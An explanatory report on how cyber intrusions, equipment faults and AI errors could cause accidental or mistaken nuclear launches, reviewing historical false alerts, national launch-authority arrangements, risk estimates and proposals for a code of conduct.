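# Codes of conduct to prevent accidental nuclear war caused by cyber operations and AI

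## Nuclear command systems and the ways a launch can happen by mistake

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, advise its leaders and send launch orders to its forces. The nine states with nuclear weapons each run their own system. They are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command* (Crawford, 2026) puts their combined stock at more than 12,000 weapons. Much of the equipment in the longer-established nuclear states dates from the Cold War, and governments are now adding digital networks and artificial intelligence (AI) to it. A software fault, a hostile intrusion or a wrong output from an AI system could therefore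 contribute to a decision to launch or, in the worst case, fire a weapon without anyone deciding to. To reduce this danger, some specialists want nuclear-armed states to adopt a code of conduct for NC3, a set of politically agreed rules that are not legally binding, but no such code exists yet.

### From sensor to weapon

Public sources describe the American chain better than any other. In *On the Precipice*, the former Pentagon adviser Hays (2026) traces it through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites will probably be the first to detect a missile, from the heat of its engine. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then track the missile over the Arctic. Commanders want both kinds of evidence, a requirement known as "dual phenomenology", because whatever fools an infrared detector is unlikely to produce a radar track at the same moment. The requirement guards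 against coincidence better than against an intruder who has reached the point where the two data streams meet.

Software then merges the streams and tries to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and planted data. Officers assess the result in a series of conferences over secure lines. A threat assessment conference comes early in the series, and a 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape went no further than that stage. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

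The president receives a briefing on the incoming attack and the options for responding. A military aide always stays nearby with the "football", a satchel that holds a menu of prepared strikes. To order a strike, the president answers a challenge from the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The centre turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, which identifies the plan and its timing and carries the codes that unlock the weapons. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long, according to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of launch authority in all nine nuclear-armed states. It travels by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which aircraft transmit through long trailing antennas to reach submerged submarines.

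At least two of the people who receive a launch order check that it is genuine. Launching land-based missiles normally requires four officers, two in each of two separate capsules, to turn their keys together. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch.

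All of this has to happen while the incoming missile is in flight. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for one from a nearby submarine or a regional rival. The leader has only part of that time to decide, because detection and the conferences come first, and crews then need time to receive and carry out the order before the warheads land. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide what to do about a blip on a radar screen. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, the entire flight may take little longer than that.

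AI could be used at several of these stages. Pranay Vaddi, a former US official who worked on arms control at the White House, suggested in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI* that it might detect an attack sooner and so give a president more time. Hays sees the same possibility, but he also reports the worry that automated advice during a crisis would make a miscalculation more likely.

### Accidental, unauthorised and mistaken launch

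In an accidental launch, a technical fault or human slip fires the weapon without any authority having decided to. For example, a failing component in a launch control unit might send a valid firing signal. In an unauthorised launch, someone without the authority to do so orders the weapon's use or carries it out, as when a crew bypasses its own locks and fires. In a mistaken launch, a leader gives a valid order to retaliate because false data has led them to believe that missiles are on their way.

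Keys, codes and two-person checks guard against accidents and rogue crews, but they do very little to stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false warning. In that case, every code would be genuine and every officer would be doing what the law requires. Preventing such a launch depends on the sensors, the people who assess their data and the leader's willingness to doubt the warning.

A cyber intrusion could in principle cause any of the three. Crawford's examples include false signals fed to early warning radars and satellites, which might lead to a mistaken launch, and attacks on the computers behind the launch process, which might lead to an unauthorised one. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Lindsay (2019) points out that hackers make mistakes, and a spy who only meant to read a system could break it and cause an accident. He also stresses how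 hard it is to break into these networks remotely and stay undetected, so the forged launch order seen in films is probably the least likely of these routes.

An AI error leads most directly to a mistaken launch, in which software classifies something harmless as an attack, or presents a weak indication of one as strong, and people act on the result. Such an error could cause an accidental launch only if a state had given software control over arming or firing. It could contribute to an unauthorised launch if a program that verifies orders accepted a forged one.

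### The always/never dilemma and launch on warning

Locks and checks that prevent an unwanted launch can also prevent an intended one, so a state cannot keep adding them until an accident is impossible. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, or they deter nobody, and they must never go off otherwise. Military writers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. According to Lindsay, the two conflict because weapons that are kept ready or fire automatically are more likely to go off inadvertently, while weapons that are heavily safeguarded and kept apart from the command network are more likely to be lost in a crisis before anyone can use them.

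A permissive action link, which locks a weapon until someone enters a code, stops a rogue crew from using it, but also prevents retaliation if an attack kills everyone who holds the codes. The British government has said that such locks are not relevant to its submarines, because so many people on board have to act together. It worries more that an attack could destroy the government in London, so each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of the four submarines, with instructions for that case. The letters make retaliation possible after the government's destruction, but they also leave an isolated crew to work out whether the capital has been destroyed or the radio link has failed.

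Delegating launch authority involves the same trade-off. Lewis and Tertrais write that from 1957 to 1968, American commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision or no way to reach the president. This made a nuclear response more certain, but it also meant more people could start a nuclear war. Russia's last-resort system, Perimetr, allows duty officers to launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire, but only if the leadership has switched the system on, nuclear explosions on Russian soil are confirmed, and all contact with the authorities has been lost. An intruder who only cut communications would meet just one of these three conditions.

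Cyber operations threaten both the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and the requirement that they never launch otherwise. An intruder who can disable an enemy's NC3 could stop an ordered launch but, as Lindsay notes, has to keep that ability secret or lose it. A government that suspects such an intrusion but cannot find it has a reason to delegate launch authority earlier or fire sooner, and either step makes a mistaken or unauthorized launch more likely.

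The earliest a state can fire is launch on warning, in which it responds to sensor reports before any warhead has landed. This appeals to states with missiles in silos, because rivals know where the silos are and may destroy the missiles if the leader waits. Hays sets this option beside two slower ones, replying after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack before choosing a response. A state that waits can lose many of its weapons, but it can recognize a false alert more reliably than any sensor could, because nothing explodes. A leader who launches on warning has to act without that evidence.

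The United States keeps the option to launch on warning. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of all three responses, and it leaves adversaries to guess which one it would choose. Russia's published deterrence policy lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against its territory among the conditions for nuclear use. The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is moving towards the same posture under the name "early warning counterstrike". Britain and France need this option much less because they keep submarines at sea that an attacker would be unlikely to find. Evidence on India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan is thin. Lewis and Tertrais consider a fully disarming surprise attack so improbable for most countries that states could adjust launch on warning without undermining deterrence. Proposals to lengthen decision time build on that judgement.

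### Nine national systems

No rule of international law tells a state how to build its NC3, and Crawford finds no common practice either. Lewis and Tertrais found these arrangements in 2019:

| State | Who may order nuclear use | Others with a known or likely part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Defense secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs may advise; neither has a veto |
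| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official authenticate the order |
| France | President alone | Head of the president's military office authenticates; a separate security chain verifies |
| China | Central Military Commission, under its chairman | Politburo Standing Committee, perhaps |
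| Israel | Prime minister together with at least one other authority | Probably the defence minister |
| India | Political Council, with the final word for the prime minister | National security adviser, probably as authenticator |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Military chiefs as members; a majority suffices if consensus fails |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Senior officers, perhaps |

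Law and practice can differ considerably. China's arrangement is formally collective, but in 2019 Xi Jinping was the only civilian on the commission, and Lewis and Tertrais thought the decision would probably be his alone. Experts differ somewhat on Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably all have to approve a launch, though it is unsure whether all three are strictly required. Lewis and Tertrais follow Russian doctrine in placing the decision with the president, and treat the exact role of the other two as an open question.

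Even where one person has the authority to order a launch, that person cannot physically carry it out. Crews far down the chain of command fire the weapons, and every nuclear-armed state except North Korea claims to require two people at some point between the order and the launch. North Korea has since moved further from such checks with a law of September 2022 that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

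Pakistan also changed its system in 2025, when a constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post that the army chief, Asim Munir, now also holds. The amendment also created a commander for a new National Strategic Command, which brings the nuclear forces of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. Outlook India's *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan* reported in August 2026 that the National Command Authority, under the prime minister, keeps the final say on nuclear use. But according to *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan's New Defence Laws* (Rickenstorf, 2026), the legislation that followed the amendment strengthened Munir's hold over the armed forces and the strategic command.

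States also differ in how ready their nuclear weapons are to launch. In 2019 China still stored warheads apart from missiles, and Pakistan's strategic forces did not control the warheads in peacetime. This separation gives people more time to notice a false alert. It is not possible on submarine patrols, where warheads have to travel with the missiles. Lewis and Tertrais observed in War on the Rocks that several countries were putting nuclear missiles on submarines for the first time.

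### What a code of conduct would add

This variety makes common rules hard to write. For example, requiring two senior officials to agree on every launch decision would roughly match Israel's practice but overturn that of the United States. The variety is also part of the argument for common rules. Cold War thinking about nuclear command was based on two adversaries who had studied each other for decades. After a workshop on the nine national systems, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues concluded that only a global approach would work, starting with up-to-date profiles of each system.

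A state that breaks a code of conduct may face political consequences, but it does not incur the legal responsibility that comes with breaking a treaty. Governments can accept a code without ratification and leave it just as easily. A confidence-building measure is a narrower voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret. A code can combine several such measures with rules that a state applies within its own system, such as who must approve a launch.

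Crawford, who has drafted a code of this kind, prefers it to a treaty because states have grown reluctant to negotiate security treaties, and the secrecy around NC3 makes a binding agreement about its design even less likely. Her precedent is the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, under which states announce missile tests and space launches in advance and declare their missile policies every year. Its 144 subscribing states include five with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and India). China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not subscribed. The comparison has a weakness beyond membership, because other countries can detect a missile test by satellite and radar, but no outsider can see whether a government keeps two people in its launch procedure.

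## How faults, intrusions and AI errors produce false alerts and unwanted launches

The serious false missile warnings on the public record came from natural phenomena, faulty equipment or staff mistakes. An intruder or an AI system could cause similar warnings, but nobody has publicly traced a nuclear false alert to either. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system when they wrote *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. They used past accidents to identify what an intruder might cause deliberately. This is a reasonable way to look for weak points, but an accident at a weak point does not prove that an outsider could reach it.

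### Sensors

Engineers have to make warning sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch, so the sensors also detect many harmless events. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the resulting conferences among American duty officers in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences", the lowest level of the warning procedure, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 evaluations. Only four episodes in that period went up to the next level, the threat assessment conference.

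Sensor readings led to two of the four alerts. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one wrongly appeared to reach the United States. Twenty years earlier a radar in Greenland had reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

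The best-known sensor failure occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when his screens reported one American missile launch, then four more. The new Oko satellites watched the American missile fields from a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of their infrared sensors. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had probably lined up so that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

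Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched, according to the British think tank Chatham House. Bad weather prevented a visual check. But no radar had confirmed the missiles, and he could not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the alert was real at 50/50. Chatham House estimates that he had eight to 15 minutes for checks.

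Petrov's supervisors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader all stood between him and a launch, so popular accounts go too far when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war single-handed. Forden and colleagues also think the computers may have sent the warning to the General Staff without waiting for him. His report still mattered because in it he told those people not to believe the warning. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields, so that a reflection could no longer trigger false detections on every satellite at once.

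The Norwegian rocket incident began on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled an American Trident submarine missile. The sensors worked, but the radar crews had not been told about the launch, although Norway had sent Russia a letter about it five weeks earlier. According to the Nuclear Museum, President Boris Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Chatham House records another version, in which officials staged the activation a day late to show that Russian forces were ready.

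Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was flying away from their territory, which ended the alert, according to a history published by the US European Command (EUCOM). Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) also concludes that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down. Official documents are too scarce to establish how many minutes this took or how seriously anyone considered retaliating.

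Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that an intruder might target the sensors themselves, by tampering with infrared detectors during manufacture or jamming the satellites. They think a third party would be most likely to fake an attack, since a state planning a real one would rather blind the sensors to hide it.

However, disabling early-warning sensors could also raise an alarm. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) cite the command specialist Bruce Blair on American procedures for a nuclear crisis, under which officers could count an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. Russian doctrine has treated an attack on early-warning systems similarly. Officers could therefore mistake an outage caused by a blown fuse or a clumsy intrusion for evidence of a missile attack.

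An AI classifier, a program that sorts signals into launches and everything else, could mistake a harmless signal for a launch or miss a real one. Such programs learn from examples, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations. The sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm is the sort of event a developer would not have thought to include. Chatham House draws the same lesson from the case, and doubts that programmers could anticipate every outcome or ensure that a system trained in one environment works in another.

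### Software that merges the data

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on the live warning screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs missile warning. The screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw the same thing.

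Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that the White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded under the heading *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. In less than six minutes, they had judged the attack false. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him aboard.

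Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the event is still known as the training tape incident. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation came from test software and nobody could explain how it had entered the live system. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, reports that the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would have to test software on the live system again.

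The next failure occurred as data left NORAD's computers. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while screens at the Pentagon showed a different attack.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that packaged NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts an attack warning with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning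 of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that some crews started their engines a second time.

Hart and Goldwater list three clues that exposed the June error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues existed only because the broken chip behaved at random. An intruder in control of the same equipment could have sent every command post the same believable attack data, leaving the lack of sensor detections as the officers' only clue that the attack was false.

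Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one set of radars sent data directly to all four main command posts. All other sensors reported only through NORAD. After the June alerts, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare the direct data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. A program that merges all the data could prevent that comparison unless officers can still see what each sensor reported. Conventional software could cause the same problem, but AI makes it easier to merge many kinds of data and harder to trace how the program reached its result.

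Official reviewers disagreed about how dangerous these alerts were. Brown found the 1979 episode reassuring overall because people had overruled the computers, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alerts had brought the country close to nuclear war. But GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the outcome might have been worse if the alerts had come during a crisis in US-Soviet relations or coincided with a Soviet missile test.

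Officers caught every error within minutes, but they did so in peacetime, when nothing else pointed to war. They also had to take precautions before they were sure whether the warnings were real, and those precautions can alarm the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter about the 1979 alert. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a defense official would not rule it out.

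### Why two alarms may be worth little more than one

The requirement for two kinds of sensor protects a country only if the sensors do not make the same mistake at the same time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. Each of two sensors detects a real attack 99% of the time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alert on a day without an attack.

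If both alarms sound on the same day and the sensors' errors are independent, an attack is about 50% likely. Over a million days there would be one real attack on average, and both sensors would detect it with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance of two false alerts on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the same period would also produce one false double alarm on average.

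Suppose instead that the sensors share a fault, such as a flaw in software they both use, so that the second sensor repeats the first one's error 10% of the time. Both sensors then give a false alert on about 1 day in 10,000, or roughly 100 days in a million, compared with one real attack in the same period. When both sensors give an alert, the chance of a real attack is therefore only about 1%.

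In a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day, before any alarm, might be 1 in 1,000. A million such days would include 1,000 real attacks, and both sensors would detect about 980 of them. Both sensors would still give a false alert on the same day about once if their errors are independent, and about 100 times if they share the fault.

| Chance of attack before the alarms | After two alarms with independent errors | After two alarms with a shared fault |
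|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (ordinary day) | about 50% | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | about 99.9% | about 91% |

When both sensors raise an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 0.98p / (0.98p + f(1 − p)), where p is the chance of attack before the alarms and f is the chance that both sensors raise a false alert on a day without an attack. A shared fault makes f about a hundred times larger, and better sensors would not compensate for that. Halving each sensor's false-alert rate without fixing the shared fault would raise the chance that the alarms are real on an ordinary day only from 1% to about 2%.

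A leader who hears that two independent systems agree might therefore put the chance of an attack at 50% when it is really 1%. In a crisis, a 91% chance sounds close to certain, but about one double alarm in eleven would still be false. Petrov faced this problem when other satellites in the network repeated the warning he was trying to check.

Two differently designed sensors can share a fault when their data pass through the same software library, or when a single AI model interprets both. An intruder in that software could make the second sensor raise an alarm whenever the first does. The second alarm would then add no information, and on an ordinary day the chance of an attack would stay at about 1 in 1,000, as it is after one alarm. Nobody outside the nuclear establishments knows how often real sensors share errors, so the 10% figure is only an illustration. A state that adds AI to its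 warning system would need to measure the real figure, which it could do by feeding both channels the same misleading data and counting how often they fail together.

The crisis row is also weak because intelligence staff have to judge the chance of attack before the alarms. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave that judgement the same weight as satellites and radars, and a positive indication from any two of the three was enough for high confidence. If a tense week had led intelligence staff to give a positive indication, one faulty sensor could have been enough to meet that standard. With the invented numbers, however, a single alarm in a crisis makes an attack only about 50% likely.

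### Advice to leaders

The people who decide on a launch hear a summary of the evidence, which can leave out the doubts. In 1983, the Soviet computer left them out when it gave its warning the highest grade of reliability. That grade made Petrov, who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, suspicious because he did not think the system could technically justify it under those conditions. A president or prime minister would rarely know enough to have the same suspicion.

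People who relay warnings can also leave out information. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that a military aide once woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report the launch of about 250 Soviet missiles. The aide called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski learned that other warning systems showed no launches only in a third call, one minute before he meant to call the president. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour of that alert, and the twos in the reported numbers fit its cause, a chip that wrote twos over zeros.

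An AI assistant could shorten the delay in assessing an alert by immediately listing which sensors agree and which report nothing. It could also present weak evidence in fluent, confident prose, and no public incident shows how often this would happen in a real warning centre. The rules on human control should address how far leaders defer to such advice.

### Orders and weapons

A communications fault can cut commanders off from their weapons. In October 2010 a hardware failure interrupted communication with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that a cyberattack could have done the same. Malware can also disable monitoring systems by chance. In 2003 a computer worm spreading across the internet got into a civilian nuclear power station in Ohio and shut down a safety display for five hours. A government that lost contact with its forces or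 with a rival's leaders during a crisis might mistake the breakdown for the start of an attack.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a forged launch order less credible than their other scenarios, though they think the risk may grow. An AI program that only routed messages could delay a genuine order or send it to the wrong place.

Weapons can fail too. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). That August the Indian Air Force instead blamed three officers, whom it dismissed after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedure, according to Kadidal (2022) in the defence publication Janes.

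The air force said in court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box while a convoy was moving the missiles (Negi, 2024, *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?*). One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, blamed two colleagues. Kazmi, an analyst at a Pakistani think tank, quotes Sharma's claim that they had overridden safety messages on a screen and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon.

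Nobody stopped the BrahMos missile in flight after India accidentally fired it into Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, according to *India Explains the BrahMos Accident in Pakistani Territory*, on the Turkish defence site TurDef. The Indian government told the Delhi High Court that the accident could have led to war, as reported in The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. This was not a nuclear launch, and nuclear weapons usually have additional locks. But a Pakistani official described the BrahMos as nuclear-capable, and radar cannot show what kind of warhead an approaching missile carries. An accidental launch of a conventional missile could therefore cause a false nuclear alert in the country it is approaching.

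An intruder might also hide malicious code in a weapon's components before delivery. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worry more that the weapon's owner would find the code during a crisis than that the code would fire the weapon. The owner would not know how many other weapons were affected, and might feel pressure to use those that still worked. They add that a false but believable claim to have planted such code could have the same effect.

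### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate from this record the probability that a mistaken launch would lead to war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could lead to it. On the main branch, a false alert has to occur, officers have to pass it to the president as credible, and the president has to decide to fire. For crises, the tree also includes a minor alert that nobody explains before time runs out.

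The model treats false alerts as random events that arrive at a constant average rate, and takes the rate from American figures for 1977 to 1983. It puts the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis at about 2%, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. It then runs 10,000 times, each time drawing different values for the uncertain inputs. The results depend heavily on whether leaders would ever believe an alert when relations are calm:

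| Assumption | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the range is 350 times the lower end in the first row and 5,000 times in the second. The fact that no such war has happened hardly narrows these ranges. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chance of avoiding one for the 37 years the model covers would be about 47%, and with a risk of 0.02% it would be over 99%. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the absence of a war is strong evidence only against estimates above about 8% a year.

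The probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alert is the most important input and the one with the least evidence. No leader has done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which a leader may have considered it. Where they had no failures to count, they started by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which nothing went wrong. After a single harmless case, that method still gives an average probability of one in three. Much of the estimated risk may therefore reflect the starting assumption.

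The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian systems behave like American ones, and it relies on old data because NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs, including the chance of a crisis, are probably too high. But the model leaves out many ways the systems could fail, so the total could still be too low. Its most important limitation is that it assumes false alerts happen at random, when an intruder could choose to cause one in the worst week of a crisis.

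Later work has done more to refine the question than to answer it. Barrett wrote in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) widened the subject to nuclear war in general. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the techniques engineers use for power stations and spacecraft are promising here but would need much more research. The 2013 figures are best read as estimates based on Cold War data. They do not account for AI, and a government should not treat them as a current measurement.

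### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

AI is already present in parts of NC3, according to participants in a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), sorts the possible uses into eight kinds, from weapons research and maintenance to planning, communications and the direction of forces. It describes monitoring sensor data, including early warning of launches, as a current use of AI, and most of the others as possible future uses.

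The participants thought that the risk varied greatly between these uses. They considered AI relatively safe in research and development but extremely dangerous in support of launch decisions. Merging early-warning data fell somewhere between, since AI might add errors but also help analysts process more data. A program that compared a new signal with decades of records of sunlight reflections, falling debris and test launches could plausibly explain a false alert sooner than a duty officer could. It would help most as a separate check on the existing software, because if it replaced that software, its errors would reach everyone who relied on it.

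AI could also help defend the networks, for instance by spotting unusual traffic or a failing component. The Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance, limited monitoring and the search for software flaws among the less risky uses, but warns that such tools could gradually be used for more sensitive functions. A maintenance program that only reports a faulty chip poses little danger, but if it could also disconnect the faulty equipment, it could cause an outage that officers might mistake for an attack.

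The search for flaws may matter most, because attackers can do it too. AI models can now find unknown flaws in widely used software and often write the fixes. Older nuclear systems have some protection because few outsiders have their code and many of the machines are not connected to public networks. That protection weakens if someone steals a copy of the code or recognises a standard component. The flaws may also remain for a long time. As early as 1968, NORAD conceived the computer system that failed in 1979 and 1980, and Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade took five to seven years.

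The Federation of American Scientists notes proposals to build commercial systems into the next generation of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Attackers can buy the same products and spend as long as they like searching them for flaws with AI. Suppliers can repair commercial software quickly, but a nuclear command must test each repair before installing it, because a change to warning software can itself cause a false alert. The 1979 alert began with software testing. While the command tests a repair, it is still running the flawed software, and the supplier's announcement may have revealed the flaw to attackers.

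Defenders can reduce this exposure by looking for flaws before attackers do. After the June alerts, technicians audited over 400 of NORAD's circuits by hand and found wiring errors. In 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. An AI model running on an isolated network could examine that much code before the system entered service and again after every change. It could not prove that the system was free of flaws, and attackers could use its findings to break in, so NORAD would have to guard them as closely as launch codes.

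## How official and unofficial talks can identify the risks

A government can search its own warning software for flaws, but it cannot work out alone how a rival's officers would react to finding foreign code in their network, or which of its precautions they would mistake for the start of an attack. The rival knows more about this but has good reasons to keep quiet. If its officers explain what would confuse a satellite, they also reveal how to confuse it. Admitting that a launch order might not get through could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy might decide that it could strike first and prevent retaliation.

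Governments may also gain by misleading each other, so what a delegation says about how its government would react is weak evidence. A state that wants to keep spies out of its command networks might say that it would treat any intrusion as the start of a war, whether or not it would. If the rival believes this, it may spy less, but it will also expect war the next time someone catches one of its hackers.

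Outside experts can sometimes discuss these risks more freely than officials can. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) brought American and Russian specialists together in Moscow in 2019 and continued the talks online through 2020 and 2021. These were track 2 talks, in which only people outside government take part. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) explains that officials find this subject hard to discuss with a nuclear competitor even when relations are good, so unofficial experts can try out ideas first. Its questions include when probing a network becomes an attack and how either side would react to a probe. In track 1.5 talks, officials join the outside experts, usually in a personal capacity. The officials know more about the real systems but have to be more careful about what they say.

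### What states can share

Definitions are the easiest information for governments to exchange, and governments need them more than one might expect. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry called the technology AI, while the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Researchers normally reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, which would exclude a program that sorts radar signals. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the two governments had defined an "incident". The word could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

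States can also explain parts of their doctrine without describing their networks. For example, a government could say whether it distinguishes spying from sabotage, or whether its officers would treat the loss of a warning satellite as a sign of attack.

American and Russian engineers can discuss generic failure scenarios without revealing where their own equipment is weak, because these scenarios describe faults that any digital system might have. The specialists in the NTI dialogue considered faked sensor data, tampered components, broken communications, and a spying operation that the victim discovers and mistakes for a hidden "time bomb". Washington and Moscow might blame each other for such an operation when a third party is responsible.

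States could use talks to discuss old incidents. Any engineer can still learn from the failure of the chip that caused the American false alerts of June 1980, even though the chip is no longer in use. The exchange would be uneven, though, because American archives hold far more public documents on false alerts than Russian or Chinese ones. States could also compare how they review their systems, including how often they do it and whether the reviewers are independent of the people who built the equipment.

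States will not disclose network diagrams, unrepaired flaws, the error rates of their sensors or the exact timetable for a launch decision. They also will not reveal which systems they have broken into, because they would lose their access. A state might therefore know about a danger in a rival's warning network that the rival has missed, and say nothing. Talks are unlikely ever to reveal that danger, which is one reason some experts want states to stay out of each other's nuclear networks entirely.

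### Fail-safe reviews and self-assessment

States have to do most of the detailed work internally. In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that someone could use them by mistake or without authority. The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022 requires the defense secretary to conduct such a review, covering the weapons, command and control, and the system that warns of attacks and assesses them. The Biden administration announced the review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. An earlier US commission, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, examined fail-safe measures in the early 1990s, and the Navy later added coded launch controls to its ballistic-missile submarines.

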